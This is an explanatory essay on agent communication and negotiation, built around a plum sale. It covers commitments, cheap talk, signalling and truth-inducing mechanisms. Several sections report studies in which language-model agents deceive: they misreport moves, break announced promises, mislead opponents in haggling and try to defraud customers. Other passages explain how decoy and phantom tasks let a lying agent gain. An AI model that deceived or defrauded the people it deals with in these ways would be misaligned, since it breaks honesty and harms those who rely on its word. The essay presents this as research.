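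Two of the operations, cancel and delegate, could let a dishonest debtor escape a commitment, because the formal definitions do not require the creditor's consent for either. A seller that found a better customer could cancel its promise, or delegate the delivery to a grower with no plums. Singh's remedy is the metacommitment, a commitment that governs other commitments. For example, members of a marketplace might commit to compensate the other side whenever they cancel.

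The following log applies these ideas to the plum sale. The agents have settled on 8 a box, or 400 for the lot. The deadlines are an addition to Yolum and Singh's scheme.

| Day | Message or event | Seller's commitment to deliver | Buyer's commitment to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buyer's agent calls for proposals | None | None |
| 1 | Seller's agent proposes 8 a box, with delivery by day 5 | Created: C(seller, buyer, buyer accepts, boxes arrive by day 5) | None |
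| 2 | Buyer's agent accepts | Condition met, so the seller owes delivery | Created: C(buyer, seller, boxes arrive by day 5, buyer pays 400 within two days of delivery) |
| 4 | The boxes arrive | Discharged | Condition met, so the buyer owes 400 by day 6 |
| 7 | No payment has arrived | Discharged | Violated |

An observer identifies the violator by looking for a commitment that nobody has cancelled or released, whose condition has come true, and whose deadline has passed without the result. On day 7 there is one such commitment, and its debtor, the buyer, is the violator. If the boxes had not arrived by day 5, the seller would have been the violator, and the buyer's commitment would have expired because its condition could no longer come true.

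The observer does not need to know what either agent believed or intended. A seller that takes an order only to keep it from a competitor breaks FIPA's sincerity condition on day 1, but nobody can see that. Under the commitment approach, the seller violates nothing until the plums fail to arrive, and then everyone with access to the log can see who is responsible.

### Who has to go first

The choice of condition matters a great deal when the two sides do not trust each other. *Azorus* (2025), a system for programming agents with commitments, includes an example with a seller, a buyer and a bank. The seller commits to ship if payment arrives, and the buyer commits to pay if the shipment arrives. Each side has five seconds to meet the other's condition. If each waits for the other to act, both commitments expire and the sale fails, but neither side has violated its commitment.

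In the plum log, the seller is committed to deliver once the buyer accepts, even if the buyer hasn't paid, so the seller has to move first. In Yolum and Singh's version of NetBill, a protocol for selling goods online, the merchant likewise commits to send the goods once the customer has promised to pay. NetBill protects the merchant by encrypting the goods and supplying the key only after the customer pays. The plum seller has no such protection, so if it delivers first, it takes the full risk of non-payment.

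Commitments make the order of messages more flexible. The original NetBill protocol starts with a customer's request for a quote and follows a fixed series of steps. When its messages carry commitments, a merchant can also send an unrequested quote, or send the goods first as a free trial. An observer can still check compliance by looking for unfulfilled commitments, whatever order the messages came in.

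In *Commitment Machines*, Yolum and Singh show how commitments give meaning to the states of a protocol. They used a planning program to find two routes through the protocol to a state in which the merchant had sent the goods and the customer owed the price. In one, the merchant sent a quote, the customer accepted, and the merchant sent the goods. In the other, the customer accepted without waiting for a quote. For agents too simple to reason this way, a designer can convert the commitments into a table of states and permitted moves.

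### Keeping the log

The plum log depends on everyone seeing the same events in the same order. Suppose the seller's agent withdraws its offer on day 2 while the buyer's acceptance is on its way. The buyer's record shows an acceptance followed by a withdrawal, so the seller owes 50 boxes. The seller's record, which is equally accurate, shows a withdrawal followed by an acceptance of an offer that no longer existed, so the seller owes nothing. Chopra and colleagues point out that agents on a real network constantly face this problem, since their messages can cross and there is no central record. Wooldridge's small language avoids it by making each sender wait until the other side has received the message.

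*Tosca* (2017) generates protocols under which agents reach compatible conclusions about their commitments without a central record. Newer tools also let each agent keep its own record. In *Azorus*, each agent stores only the messages it has sent and received, and the software works out from them which commitments exist. The example protocol allows 658 complete sequences of sending and receiving. In one, the seller ships the goods before receiving the buyer's acceptance, because the bank's payment arrived first.

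The commitments in *Azorus* have deadlines and can refer to each other. The software tracks five events for each commitment: someone creates it, its condition comes true, the debtor fulfils it, it expires, or the debtor violates it. The offer that commits the seller to ship also commits it to give a refund if it takes payment and fails to ship on time. The refund must cover at least the amount paid and has its own deadline, so a seller that keeps the money past that deadline violates a second commitment.

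Cupid, the language in which *Azorus* states commitments, can also turn them into queries on a database of messages. A marketplace could use such a query to list every overdue delivery. According to *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols*, the tools for verifying and running message protocols are stable, but Cupid is still in beta and *Azorus* in alpha.

An empty entry in the log can be hard to interpret. A seller that has shipped the plums and received no payment cannot tell whether the buyer never paid or the network lost the message. Mandrake, another tool in the suite, lets a programmer specify how to respond, such as by sending a reminder once a day for up to five days. If the reminders go unanswered, a lost message becomes a less likely explanation, though still a possible one.

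The log also depends on someone reporting what happens outside it. "The boxes arrive" is an event in a warehouse, and the observer learns of it from a message. If the seller's agent reports a delivery and the buyer's agent denies it, the log contains two conflicting claims. A bank can vouch for a payment and a carrier for a delivery, provided both principals trust them.

### Claims about hidden facts

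Assertions are harder to handle than promises. Singh borrows the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's idea that anyone who makes a statement makes three claims at once, and turns each claim into a commitment. If the seller's agent informs the buyer's agent that the plums are sound, it takes on these commitments:

| Claim | What the seller's agent commits to | How an observer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The plums are sound | Challenge the claim and examine the fruit |
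| Subjective | The agent believes that they are sound | Infer its beliefs from its other messages and actions |
| Practical | The agent has reason to know, a commitment it owes to the whole group | Appeal to an authority the group recognises |

In this scheme, an agent still publicly vouches for its own sincerity. An observer might catch the seller's agent being insincere if it told an insurer on the same day that the crop was bruised. Singh accepts that chances to catch an agent this way are rare, and concludes that this subjective claim is useless in open systems, where agents come from different designers and serve different interests.

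A designer could even remove the sincerity condition from the standard and keep it only as advice for agents that cooperate. A message's meaning would then depend on its place in a conversation. Yolum and Singh describe such a language, by Pitt and Mamdani, in which each message allows certain replies and the receiver picks one. An observer can check whether a reply was allowed, but a seller can give only allowed replies and still send bad plums.

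The log is not enough to check the remaining claim, the objective one. Suppose the buyer's agent opens the boxes and reports bruised fruit, and the seller's agent insists that the fruit was sound. Each has committed to the truth of its statement, and at least one has broken that commitment. The log shows the contradiction but not which agent is at fault. Either could be lying. Even the buyer's agent has a possible motive, since a false complaint might earn the buyer a refund.

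| Statement | What would show that it is false | Would the log contain it? |
|---|---|---|
| "I will deliver by day 5" | No delivery by day 5 | Yes, if a trusted party records deliveries |
| "The plums are sound" | An inspection | Only if someone arranges one |
| "The plums cost me 9 a box" | The seller's accounts | No |
| "I will not pay more than 7" | A purchase at a higher price | Yes, but the seller would welcome the purchase |

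The buyer's bluff in the last row shows another limitation. Even if the announcement counts as a commitment, the seller is the creditor, so it can release the buyer. A seller that can get 8 a box has good reason to do so. The buyer therefore faces no penalty for claiming that 7 was its limit.

Inspection by an agreed third party would settle the dispute over quality. Fornara and Colombetti, whose work Chopra and colleagues include, allow for such a party. They treat every communicative act as creating a commitment whose content becomes true or false over a stated period, and they add an institution that defines roles and powers. For example, only an agent in the role of auctioneer can open an auction by declaring it open. The plum traders could give an inspector the power to declare a delivery sound or unsound. The declaration would settle what each side owes, even if the inspector was wrong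 about the fruit.

Jones and Artikis doubt that an assertion is a commitment. They think assertions ought to be true in the same sense that meat ought to be ready after 90 minutes in the oven. This "ought" describes what happens when things go as they should, and doesn't imply that anyone has made a promise. On this view, a seller that passes on a wrong grade in good faith has made a faulty statement but has not broken a promise. Singh replies in Chopra and colleagues that there are two types of commitment: practical commitments to bring something about, and dialectical commitments, which concern claims made in argument. For a sale, the principals can avoid the dispute by agreeing on a warranty, under which the seller pays for bruised plums whatever its agent believed.

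### What a violation costs

The buyer that failed to pay on day 6 now has plums worth 500 to it and has paid nothing. An honest purchase at 8 a box would have given it a gain of only 100. The seller has lost the 300 it spent on growing the plums. The log correctly shows that the buyer committed the violation, but that alone does not return any money to the seller.

Commitments make the effects of a message public, but Dignum objects, in Chopra and colleagues, that nothing in the theory connects a commitment to what an agent then does. In Dignum's view, replacing beliefs with commitments is "just shifting the problem to another place", unless an institution regulates agents according to their commitments and the agents accept it. Bentahar adds that an agent can clear all its commitments and still misbehave, by taking actions it had no authority to take or by breaking rules it never committed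 to.

Chopra replies that commitments express what others may expect of an agent and were never meant to control its behaviour. An agent that fails to meet those expectations is noncompliant, and whether it meets them depends on its internal design. Whether to punish a noncompliant agent, warn it or let it go is an important practical question, but a separate one, and answering it requires a way to tell who broke a commitment. Fornara and Colombetti similarly leave it to the institution to impose sanctions or spread word of an agent's reputation.

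The reply is a good defence of defining meaning by commitments. A marketplace could use its log to fine traders for missed payments, but it would have no fair way to decide whom to fine for insincere beliefs. However, the reply also includes the concession that the language gives a rival no reason to keep its word. In the plum sale, a buyer that cares only about this one transaction will pay if it expects to lose more than 400 by not paying, and that loss has to come from outside the language.

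## When a message from an interested party carries information

A buyer's agent can learn from what a seller's agent tells it, provided it knows what the seller stands to gain. This is true even though it cannot see what the seller's agent believes and their common language has no penalty for lying. Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send, binds no one and cannot be verified. "These plums are sound" is cheap talk if the buyer has to decide before it can open a box. Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that such messages can still be useful. A listener who believes a false statement makes a worse decision, which sometimes hurts the speaker too.

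Their example is a worker, Sally, who knows her own ability, and a company that can give her a demanding job or an easy one. If the easy job would bore an able Sally and the demanding one would exhaust a less able Sally, she has no reason to lie and the company can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability, the company learns nothing from what she says about her ability. The same is true of a grower that only wants the highest price for its plums, since it would call the fruit sound whatever its condition.

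### A small bias and a few words

Many relationships fall between these extremes. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard model of them. A sender who knows the state of the world sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. In the simplest version, the receiver's best action equals the state, while the sender prefers an action higher by an amount *b*, the bias, which both sides know.

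To fit this to the plums, suppose the price is already settled and the grower's name is on the boxes. The buyer has to decide what share of the fruit to sell fresh, and the rest will go into jam. The grade ω is the share that is fit to sell fresh, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The grower would like the buyer to sell slightly more than that, because fresh fruit advertises the orchard, but not much more, because shoppers remember whose plums were bad. If the buyer sells a share *a* fresh, the two sides have these losses:

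> Buyer: (*a* − ω)²
>
> Seller: (*a* − ω − *b*)²

A seller cannot credibly report an exact grade here. With a bias of 0.05, a seller with grade 0.40 would report 0.45 to a buyer that took reports at face value. If the buyer learned to subtract 0.05, the seller would report 0.50, and if the buyer subtracted more, the seller would exaggerate more. Farrell and Rabin explain that vagueness solves the problem, because when the buyer responds to only a few words, choosing the next word up may exaggerate the grade by more than the seller wants.

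Crawford and Sobel showed that in equilibrium, meaning that neither side could do better by changing its own strategy alone, the sender in effect reports only which of several intervals contains the state. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected errors in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem itself was right. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, set out the calculation for the simple version:

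1. When the buyer hears which interval the grade is in, it chooses the midpoint, which is the average grade there.
2. A seller whose grade falls exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the words on either side. Its preferred action, the boundary plus *b*, therefore lies halfway between the two midpoints.
3. It follows that each interval is longer than the one below it by 4*b*.
4. The lengths of all *N* intervals add up to 1, so the lowest has length (1 − 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*) / *N*.
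5. That length must be positive, so *N* different messages are possible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

For *b* = 1/20, the left-hand side is 0.6 with three messages and 1.2 with four, so three is the maximum.

| Seller's word | Grades it covers | Share the buyer sells fresh |
|---|---|---|
| "Poor" | 0 to 0.133 | 0.067 |
| "Fair" | 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.300 |
| "Good" | 0.467 to 1 | 0.733 |

A seller whose fruit has grade 0.40 wants the buyer to sell 0.45 of it fresh. The share the buyer chooses is 0.15 too low for the seller after the message "fair" and 0.283 too high after "good", so the seller truthfully reports "fair". The buyer learns more from "poor" than from "good", because "poor" covers a narrow range of grades and "good" covers more than half the scale.

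Three messages require a bias below 1/12, and two require a bias below 1/4. At exactly 1/4, the lower of two intervals would have no length, leaving only one message, which conveys nothing. A grower that wants the buyer to sell an extra quarter of the crop fresh cannot credibly tell the buyer even whether the fruit is better or worse than average.

The seller's incentive to exaggerate hurts the seller too. With *b* = 1/20 and three words, its average loss is about 0.018. If it could commit to reporting the exact grade, its loss would be only 0.0025 and the buyer's would be zero.

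Three words is also the best case. Every such game also has what economists call a babbling equilibrium, in which the buyer ignores the seller and the seller therefore has no reason to match its words to the fruit. Farrell and Rabin find babbling absurd between people who share a language and have no reason to deceive each other. People start from a statement's usual meaning, then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" A standard such as FIPA-ACL can supply the usual meaning, but it cannot raise the limit on what the seller can credibly convey. At this bias, an ontology with a hundred grades of plum would still support only three informative messages.

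### Choosing between equilibria

A common language helps most when the agents want the same thing and only have to agree on how to get it. In the earlier example, quoting per box and quoting for the lot are both equilibria. The seller wants the buyer to believe that it quotes per box if and only if it does. Farrell and Rabin call such a speaker self-signalling, and the buyer can believe what it says.

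Haggling also has two equilibria, one where the buyer gives way and one where the seller does, but each principal prefers a different one. In *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, Farrell (1987) studied this kind of conflict between firms considering entering a market with room for only one. Talk helped them coordinate some of the time, but even a small conflict prevented complete coordination. Farrell notes that the analysis also applies to bargaining and to the choice of compatibility standards.

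In the earlier haggling table, one round of talk may not help at all. Suppose nothing marks out either agent as the one that should give way. Without talk, each holds out half the time, the sale fails one time in four, and each principal gains 75 on average. Now suppose both agents announce their plans simultaneously, follow the announcements if they are compatible, and otherwise play as before. If the other agent announces that it will give way, an agent gets 150 by announcing that it will hold out and 75 by announcing that it will give way. If the other announces that it will hold out, those payoffs are 75 and 50. Both agents therefore always announce that they will hold out, and the sale still fails one time in four.

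*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) treats miscoordination, conflict and collusion as separate kinds of failure. Better definitions in a protocol can fix miscoordination, but they do not remove a conflict of interest, and they could make collusion easier.

Experiments with language models are harder to interpret. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had four small models play 19,200 ten-round games in pairs, half of them with a one-sentence message from each side before every move. Messages raised the share of rounds in which both agents cooperated by 26 to 30 percentage points. The games ranged from Harmony, where cooperation is each player's best move, to the Prisoner's Dilemma, where betrayal scores higher in any single round. In theory, messages should have a larger effect where interests coincide.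 But two of the models had a strange habit when they could not talk. Qwen, for instance, switched its move every round in 91.5% of its games. Some of the benefit probably came from breaking that habit, and that part is weak evidence of how the models handle incentives.

### When silence gives the answer away

So far the seller could say anything. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with a line of work that Grossman and Milgrom began in 1981, in which a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie. For example, a grower might have an inspector's certificate that it can show or withhold but cannot forge.

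Suppose plums come in four equally common grades, worth 7, 8, 9 and 10 a box to the buyer, and every grower has a certificate of grade. If nobody showed one, the buyer would value any box at the average, 8.50. Growers whose fruit is worth more would then show their certificates, which would lower the average for the rest.

| Grades without a certificate on show | Average value per box | Growers that gain by showing one |
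|---|---|---|
| 7, 8, 9, 10 | 8.50 | Those with 9 or 10 |
| 7, 8 | 7.50 | Those with 8 |
| 7 | 7.00 | None |

Economists call this process unravelling. It ends with the buyer knowing every grade, because the buyer can treat a silent grower as one with the worst fruit.

Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein point out in *Verification Required* (2026) that silence remains ambiguous if evidence is costly or sometimes unavailable. If a certificate costs the grower 1.20 a box, for example, only growers with the best plums will buy one. The buyer will value unlabelled plums at 8, the average of the other three grades, so a grower with plums worth 9 would spend 1.20 to gain 1. If certificates are free but half of all growers cannot get one, the buyer will value unlabelled plums at about 8.17. A grower with plums worth 8 can then hide its certificate and pass for one that could not get one.

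Unravelling also requires that somebody gains by having their private information known. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing. If she tells the company, it hires her for that task, which is worth 2 to her. If she says nothing, it hires her as a manager to choose the task herself, which is worth 3. Whichever task is right, she has no reason to lie, since doing the wrong one is worth only 1, but she gains by keeping quiet. She would still keep quiet if she could prove which task was right. Certificates also can't help with a fact nobody can check, such as the most a buyer would pay.

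Mahmud and colleagues tested how language models behave when only some claims can be checked. The sender in their game knew 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, half of them verifiable. Each fact it stated slightly reduced its payoff, and it received a penalty if a check exposed a lie. The receiver could make only a few checks before guessing all the facts. Five models played both roles, with 90 rounds for each pairing.

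The researchers then reran one pairing, with Grok 4.1 Fast as the sender and GPT-5 mini as the receiver, under two other sets of rules. Under cheap talk, with no checks and no costs, the sender invented and exaggerated far more. When the receiver automatically learned the truth about any fact the sender mentioned, the sender largely stopped inventing facts and left out unfavourable ones instead. The receiver's guesses were most accurate under these rules and least accurate under cheap talk.

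Receivers did not judge silence as harshly as unravelling requires. In the 24-fact games, senders left out facts that made up half or more of what mattered to them. Three of the receivers, Kimi K2, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini, guessed on average that the missing facts were about as good as usual. That could be partly reasonable, because stating a fact had a cost even for an honest sender, but it would still benefit a seller with something to hide.

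### Signals that cost a liar more

A seller who can't prove a claim can make it credible by doing something that would be too expensive if the claim were false. In the economist Michael Spence's classic example, education can reveal a worker's ability if less able workers would find the same education too difficult to be worthwhile. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) applies this idea to software agents that advertise their skills. Agents do better by advertising honestly when keeping up a false claim costs more than it brings in.

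A warranty can meet this condition. Suppose the buyer pays 8 a box for plums it believes are sound, and a jam factory pays 4 a box for any plums. A grower with 50 boxes of poor fruit gains 50 × (8 − 4) = 200 by passing them off as sound. Now suppose the grower promises to refund the price of every bruised box. If 2 of a careful grower's 50 boxes are bruised, the promise costs it 16. A careless grower with 30 bruised boxes would owe 240, which is more than it gains by lying, so it sells to the jam factory and offers no warranty.

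If buyers collect fewer than five in six of the refunds they are owed, the warranty stops working, because the careless grower expects to pay less than 200 and will offer it too. A signal that costs good and bad growers the same, such as an expensive logo, doesn't separate them. Mittal discusses a further problem with signals that rely on an outside tester. A provider and a tester can profit from colluding until callers have seen enough bad results to notice, and some skills are too expensive for anyone else to retest.

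Refusing an offer can also be a costly signal. A buyer that would pay up to 10 gives up 100 on the order by walking away from a price of 8, while a buyer that would pay up to 8.10 gives up only 5. So walking away is better evidence of a low limit than saying "I will not pay more than 7", unless the buyer can get the same fruit from another grower for 8.

### Language models as senders

Hasani Balyani and colleagues put eight language models in the sender's role in the Crawford–Sobel game and told them the state, the bias and the payoff rule. In 39,569 calls, the models never settled on vague words unless prompted to. They typically reported the true state plus the bias. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of their reports were within 0.002 of that sum. The table shows how much their messages revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (the exact state). It omits Llama 3.3 70B, which often broke the required format.

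| Bias | Most messages possible in equilibrium | Information revealed in that equilibrium | Information the models revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

Almost all messages with a positive bias were false, but almost all were still informative, because a receiver that knows the bias can subtract it. The receiver in this study was a statistical program that had learned to subtract the bias, so the sender gained nothing by exaggerating. A buyer that took the number literally would do exactly what the seller wanted, and real buyers rarely know a seller's bias precisely.

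Instructions to maximise the payoff or to be honest made almost no difference. When the researchers revealed how many intervals the equilibrium had, the four reasoning models named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, and the other four almost never did. The reasoning models can evidently be vague strategically, but vagueness would have lowered their payoff against this receiver, so the experiment does not show what they would do when vagueness would raise their payoff.

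Models lie more selectively about their own moves. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025) had 18 models choose a move and then write a free-text message about it to the other player, with 144 trials per condition and no instruction to deceive. Every model misreported its move in at least some conditions. In Matching Pennies, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the highest rate of lying was about half. Lying half the time is most useful in a game with two moves, because an opponent could reverse the messages of a player that always lied. Eleven models lied more when the other player had yet to move than when it had already moved and the message could not affect its choice. A reminder that lying is morally wrong significantly reduced lying in eight models.

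In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assigned nine models a publicly announced move in one of six games, then let them choose their actual move in private. The models made a different move from the one announced in 56.6% of scenarios, usually without mentioning in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise. Because the researchers assigned the announcements, the figure may overstate how readily models break promises they make themselves.

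*When Agents Lie* (2026) had three leading models record their plans in private and then write their own announcements. The same model broke its announcements in 0% to 98.6% of cases, depending on the game, so a single lying rate for a model means little. In the games with the most deception, over 90% of the broken announcements already contradicted the private plan. Some models treated announcements as binding and others as cheap talk, and the resulting gap in payoffs appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. A standard that defined whether announcements are binding would at least warn the models that otherwise assume they are.

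### Language models as receivers

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) measured lying and trust in the same conversations. Five models haggled with copies of themselves over groceries, with 80 trials per condition. In some conditions, one agent knew both sides' price limits, while the other knew only its own limit and a range for its opponent's. GPT-5.2, one of the five models, scored the transcripts for honesty and credulity on scales from 0 to 4. The better-informed agents averaged between 1.01 and 1.26 for honesty, where 0 meant outright lies, 1 meant misleading but technically true, and 2 meant withholding information without lying. The less-informed agents averaged between 2.25 and 2.69 for credulity, where 2 meant weighing claims critically and 3 meant tending to trust without pushing back.

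So the receivers were slightly too trusting of opponents that systematically misled them. The exact scores depend on the judging model. A second judge distinguished misleading from lying differently, but ranked the experiments in nearly the same order.

A message can also sway a receiver that distrusts the speaker. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) tested 40 configurations of open-weight models on messages from Werewolf, a game in which players with hidden roles accuse each other. Models that trusted an accuser tended to accept the accusation without considering that the accuser might be mistaken or lying. Models that did not trust the accuser still shifted their beliefs towards the accusation. In the plum sale, a buyer's agent with this tendency could correctly identify the seller as unreliable and still raise its estimate of the plums each time the seller praised them.

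*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) found a similar weakness in markets for expert services, where the seller knows better than the customer what the customer needs. Sellers with default or self-interested instructions tried to defraud customers when they could. Customers could have worked out from the sellers' profit margins which services a seller had a reason to push, but they bought whenever the price was low enough. They also took part in the market far more readily than human subjects had in a comparable experiment.

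## Negotiation rules under which lying does not pay

A buyer's agent that knows a seller's motives can give less weight to what the seller says. It can also insist on rules of trade under which the seller earns most by telling the truth. Economists call the study of such rules mechanism design. A rule is incentive-compatible if no participant can gain by misreporting what only it knows. The Contract Net, a procedure by which software agents award work to each other, lacks this property because its designer did not need it.

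### The Contract Net

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes how processors solving a problem together can divide the work. The processor that hands out a task is its manager, and the one that carries it out is its contractor. Any processor can play either role, or both at once for different tasks.

1. The manager announces the task, with a short description, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid must contain and a deadline.
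2. Each processor checks whether it meets the conditions and ranks the tasks it has heard about. When it is idle, it bids on one of them.
3. The manager ranks the bids and awards the contract.
4. The contractor does the work and reports the results, in stages if the manager wants them that way.

In Smith's example, a network of sensors maps vehicle traffic. A manager announces that it needs signals from a certain area, and sensors there reply with their positions and types. The manager then picks a set that covers the area well.

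Bidders judge their own eligibility and write their own descriptions of what they can do. A sensor has no reason to exaggerate, but a grower with bruised plums has reason to declare itself eligible for an order of sound ones. Smith's manager can also ask processors why they aren't bidding. They answer that they are busy, ineligible or more interested in other tasks, and the manager uses the answers to decide whether to wait or relax its conditions. A grower could falsely answer "busy" to make plums look scarce.

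*COALESCE* (2025), which describes a system for language-model agents to outsource tasks to each other, notes that the agents' skills are often hard to measure and their results uncertain. Even when the agents are honest, this makes it harder to compare bids and to judge whether a contractor has fulfilled its contract.

Bids are binding in Smith's protocol, but a manager can terminate a contract at any time. If that happened after a grower had spent 300 on the buyer's 50 boxes, the grower would get nothing for them.

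### Contracts with a price for leaving

Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, point out that termination without penalty worked in the Contract Net because the contractor did not mind wasted effort. By contrast, designers of systems for self-interested agents usually made contracts fully binding, even when circumstances changed.

One compromise is to list the events that would release each side from the agreement, such as a frost that ruins the crop. However, the principals may not foresee every event, and the list grows quickly if combinations of events matter. Also, if only the grower can see its orchard, it can falsely report a frost whenever it finds a better customer.

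Sandholm and Lesser propose levelled commitment contracts, which either side can leave at any time, for any reason, by paying the other a penalty fixed in advance. Because leaving doesn't depend on reporting an event such as a frost, neither side can gain by inventing one.

Suppose the seller has agreed to deliver the plums at 8 a box, which gives each principal a gain of 100, and a restaurant then offers 11. If the penalty for leaving the agreement is 100, the seller gains 250 from the restaurant, pays the buyer 100 and keeps 150, and the buyer receives as much as it would have gained from the plums. If the penalty is 200, the seller would keep only 50 by leaving, so it would deliver as agreed. A penalty of 20 would be too low, because the seller would leave for any offer above 8.40, even from customers who value the plums less than the buyer does.

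Agents may also keep a contract they would rather leave. If the buyer leaves first, the seller can take the restaurant's offer and collects the penalty of 100 instead of paying it, for a total of 350. The seller therefore does better by waiting than by leaving if it sees more than a one-in-five chance that the buyer is about to leave. When both sides wait, they can end up keeping a contract that each would have paid to escape. Sandholm and Lesser prove that, despite this reluctance, levelled commitment can raise both sides' expected payoffs and allow deals that neither would accept under full commitment.

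### Rules of Encounter

Penalizing agents for backing out of a deal does not make their original bids honest. Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin addressed this problem in a series of papers and a 1994 book, *Rules of Encounter*. They imagine companies meeting to agree on how their agents will negotiate. No company can force a rival to build an honest agent, but together they can choose rules under which a company that built a lying agent would only hurt itself.

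Whether lying pays depends heavily on what the agents are negotiating about. *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1996) concentrates on agents that can save effort by swapping tasks. A task-oriented domain consists of a set of possible tasks, a list of agents and a cost function *c*, where *c*(X) is the effort any one agent needs to do all the tasks in X. Adding tasks never lowers *c*, and *c* is zero when there are no tasks. Each agent can do its own tasks alone if the talks fail, so no agent has to accept a deal that leaves it worse off.

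An agent's gain from a deal is the cost of its original tasks minus the cost of the tasks it ends up with. A deal belongs to the negotiation set if it leaves neither agent worse off than working alone and no other deal would help one agent without hurting the other. The rules select the deal in this set with the largest product of the two agents' gains, a bargaining solution proposed by John Nash. In one procedure that reaches this deal, both agents make offers simultaneously, and neither may demand more than it did before.

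Agents declare their tasks before they negotiate, which gives them three ways to lie:

- Hiding a task they have.
- Inventing a phantom task, which they could not produce if asked.
- Inventing a decoy task, which they could produce on demand.

In the standard example, two agents deliver letters on foot from the same post office and must return there afterwards. Carrying more letters takes no extra effort, so only the distance matters. Suppose each has a letter for address A, at a distance of 2 along one road, and another for address B, at a distance of 1 along a different road. Each would walk 6 alone. If they split the addresses, the one that goes to A walks 4 and saves 2, while the other walks 2 and saves 4. They toss a coin to decide who goes to B, so each saves 3 on average.

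Now one agent claims to have a letter for address C, which is 3 beyond B.

1. The liar's own round appears to cost 12.
2. The honest agent will not go to C, because the trip would cost 8 and it can deliver its own letters for 6.
3. The liar therefore "has to" go to C. It will pass B on the way, so it takes both letters for B, and the honest agent takes those for A.
4. The liar walks to B and turns back. It saves 4 instead of 3, and the honest agent saves 2.

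The honest agent never sees that the letter to C does not exist. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's remedy is an all-or-nothing deal, in which a lottery picks one agent to deliver everything. The odds depend on the declared tasks. If the two agents' own rounds cost *c*₁ and *c*₂ and the combined round costs *C*, agent 1 gets the whole job with probability

> *p* = 1/2 + (*c*₁ − *c*₂) / 2*C*

With honest declarations, both agents have the same costs, so each gets the job half the time and saves 3 on average. The phantom letter raises both *c*₁ and *C* to 12, which raises the liar's probability of getting the job to 3/4. The liar actually walks 6 when it gets the job, so its average saving falls to 1.5. The other agent gets the job one time in four, and when it does, it asks for the letter to C and discovers the lie.

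The formula also shows how a decoy could succeed. An agent with the longer round can invent a letter that lengthens the combined round but not its own, which brings its probability of getting the job closer to one half. In another of Zlotkin and Rosenschein's examples, the agents' own rounds have lengths 6 and 4, and the combined round has length 7. If both are honest, each saves 1.5 on average. The agent with the longer round then adds a decoy letter to an address it would pass anyway, which raises the combined length to 9 and lowers its probability of getting the job from 9/14 to 11/18. It leaves out the decoy when it gets the job, so its average saving rises to 1.72, while the other agent's falls to 0.5. The liar can write the letter on the spot if anyone asks for it, and it needs to know only that its own round is longer, not which addresses the other agent has.

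Which lies benefit an agent depends on how the costs of tasks combine. In a subadditive domain, doing two sets of tasks together never costs more than doing them separately. In a concave domain, adding tasks to a set also never raises the cost by more than adding them to a smaller set within it. In a modular domain, combining two sets saves only the cost of the tasks they share. The table lists the lies that can benefit an agent under each kind of deal. A mixed deal divides the tasks into two sets and assigns them to the agents by lottery.

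| Domain | Agents split the tasks outright | Mixed deal | All-or-nothing deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subadditive, such as letters on any street plan | Hiding, phantoms, decoys | Hiding, decoys | Decoys |
| Concave, such as queries to a shared database | Hiding, phantoms, decoys | Hiding | None |
| Modular, such as faxes with a fixed charge for each destination | Hiding | Hiding | None |

In the subadditive row, the two kinds of lottery deter phantoms only if the penalty for discovery is large enough. The results also assume a fair lottery and two agents who both keep to the deal. They don't automatically carry over to agents with conflicting goals, such as the plum traders, who disagree over price.

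### A second-price auction for plums

A buyer choosing among several growers can use the payment to give them a reason to bid honestly. Suppose three growers have costs of 6, 7 and 9 a box, and the buyer will pay up to 10. Each grower submits a sealed bid. The lowest bidder wins the order and is paid the second-lowest bid for each box. This is a reverse version of the auction that the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961. If all three growers bid their costs, the cheapest wins at a price of 7 and gains 1 a box, or 50 on an order of 50 boxes.

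| Cheapest grower's bid | Outcome when the others bid 7 and 9 | Its gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5.00 | Wins and receives 7 a box | 50 |
| 6.00, its true cost | Wins and receives 7 a box | 50 |
| 6.90 | Wins and receives 7 a box | 50 |
| 7.50 | Loses to the bid of 7 | 0 |

Raising the bid cannot raise the price, because someone else's bid sets it. It can only lose the grower a profitable order. Lowering the bid risks winning an order at a loss. If a rival had bid 5.50, a bid of 5 would have won at 5.50 a box, and the grower would have lost 25 on the order.

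A grower wants to win when the lowest rival bid is above its cost and to lose when that bid is below it. Bidding its exact cost achieves both, whatever the others bid, so the grower has no reason to spy on its rivals or guess their strategies.

In a first-price auction, where the buyer pays the winner the amount it bid, the grower with the lowest costs would want to bid just under 7. If it misjudged its rivals and bid 7.50, the order would go to a grower whose plums cost more to produce.

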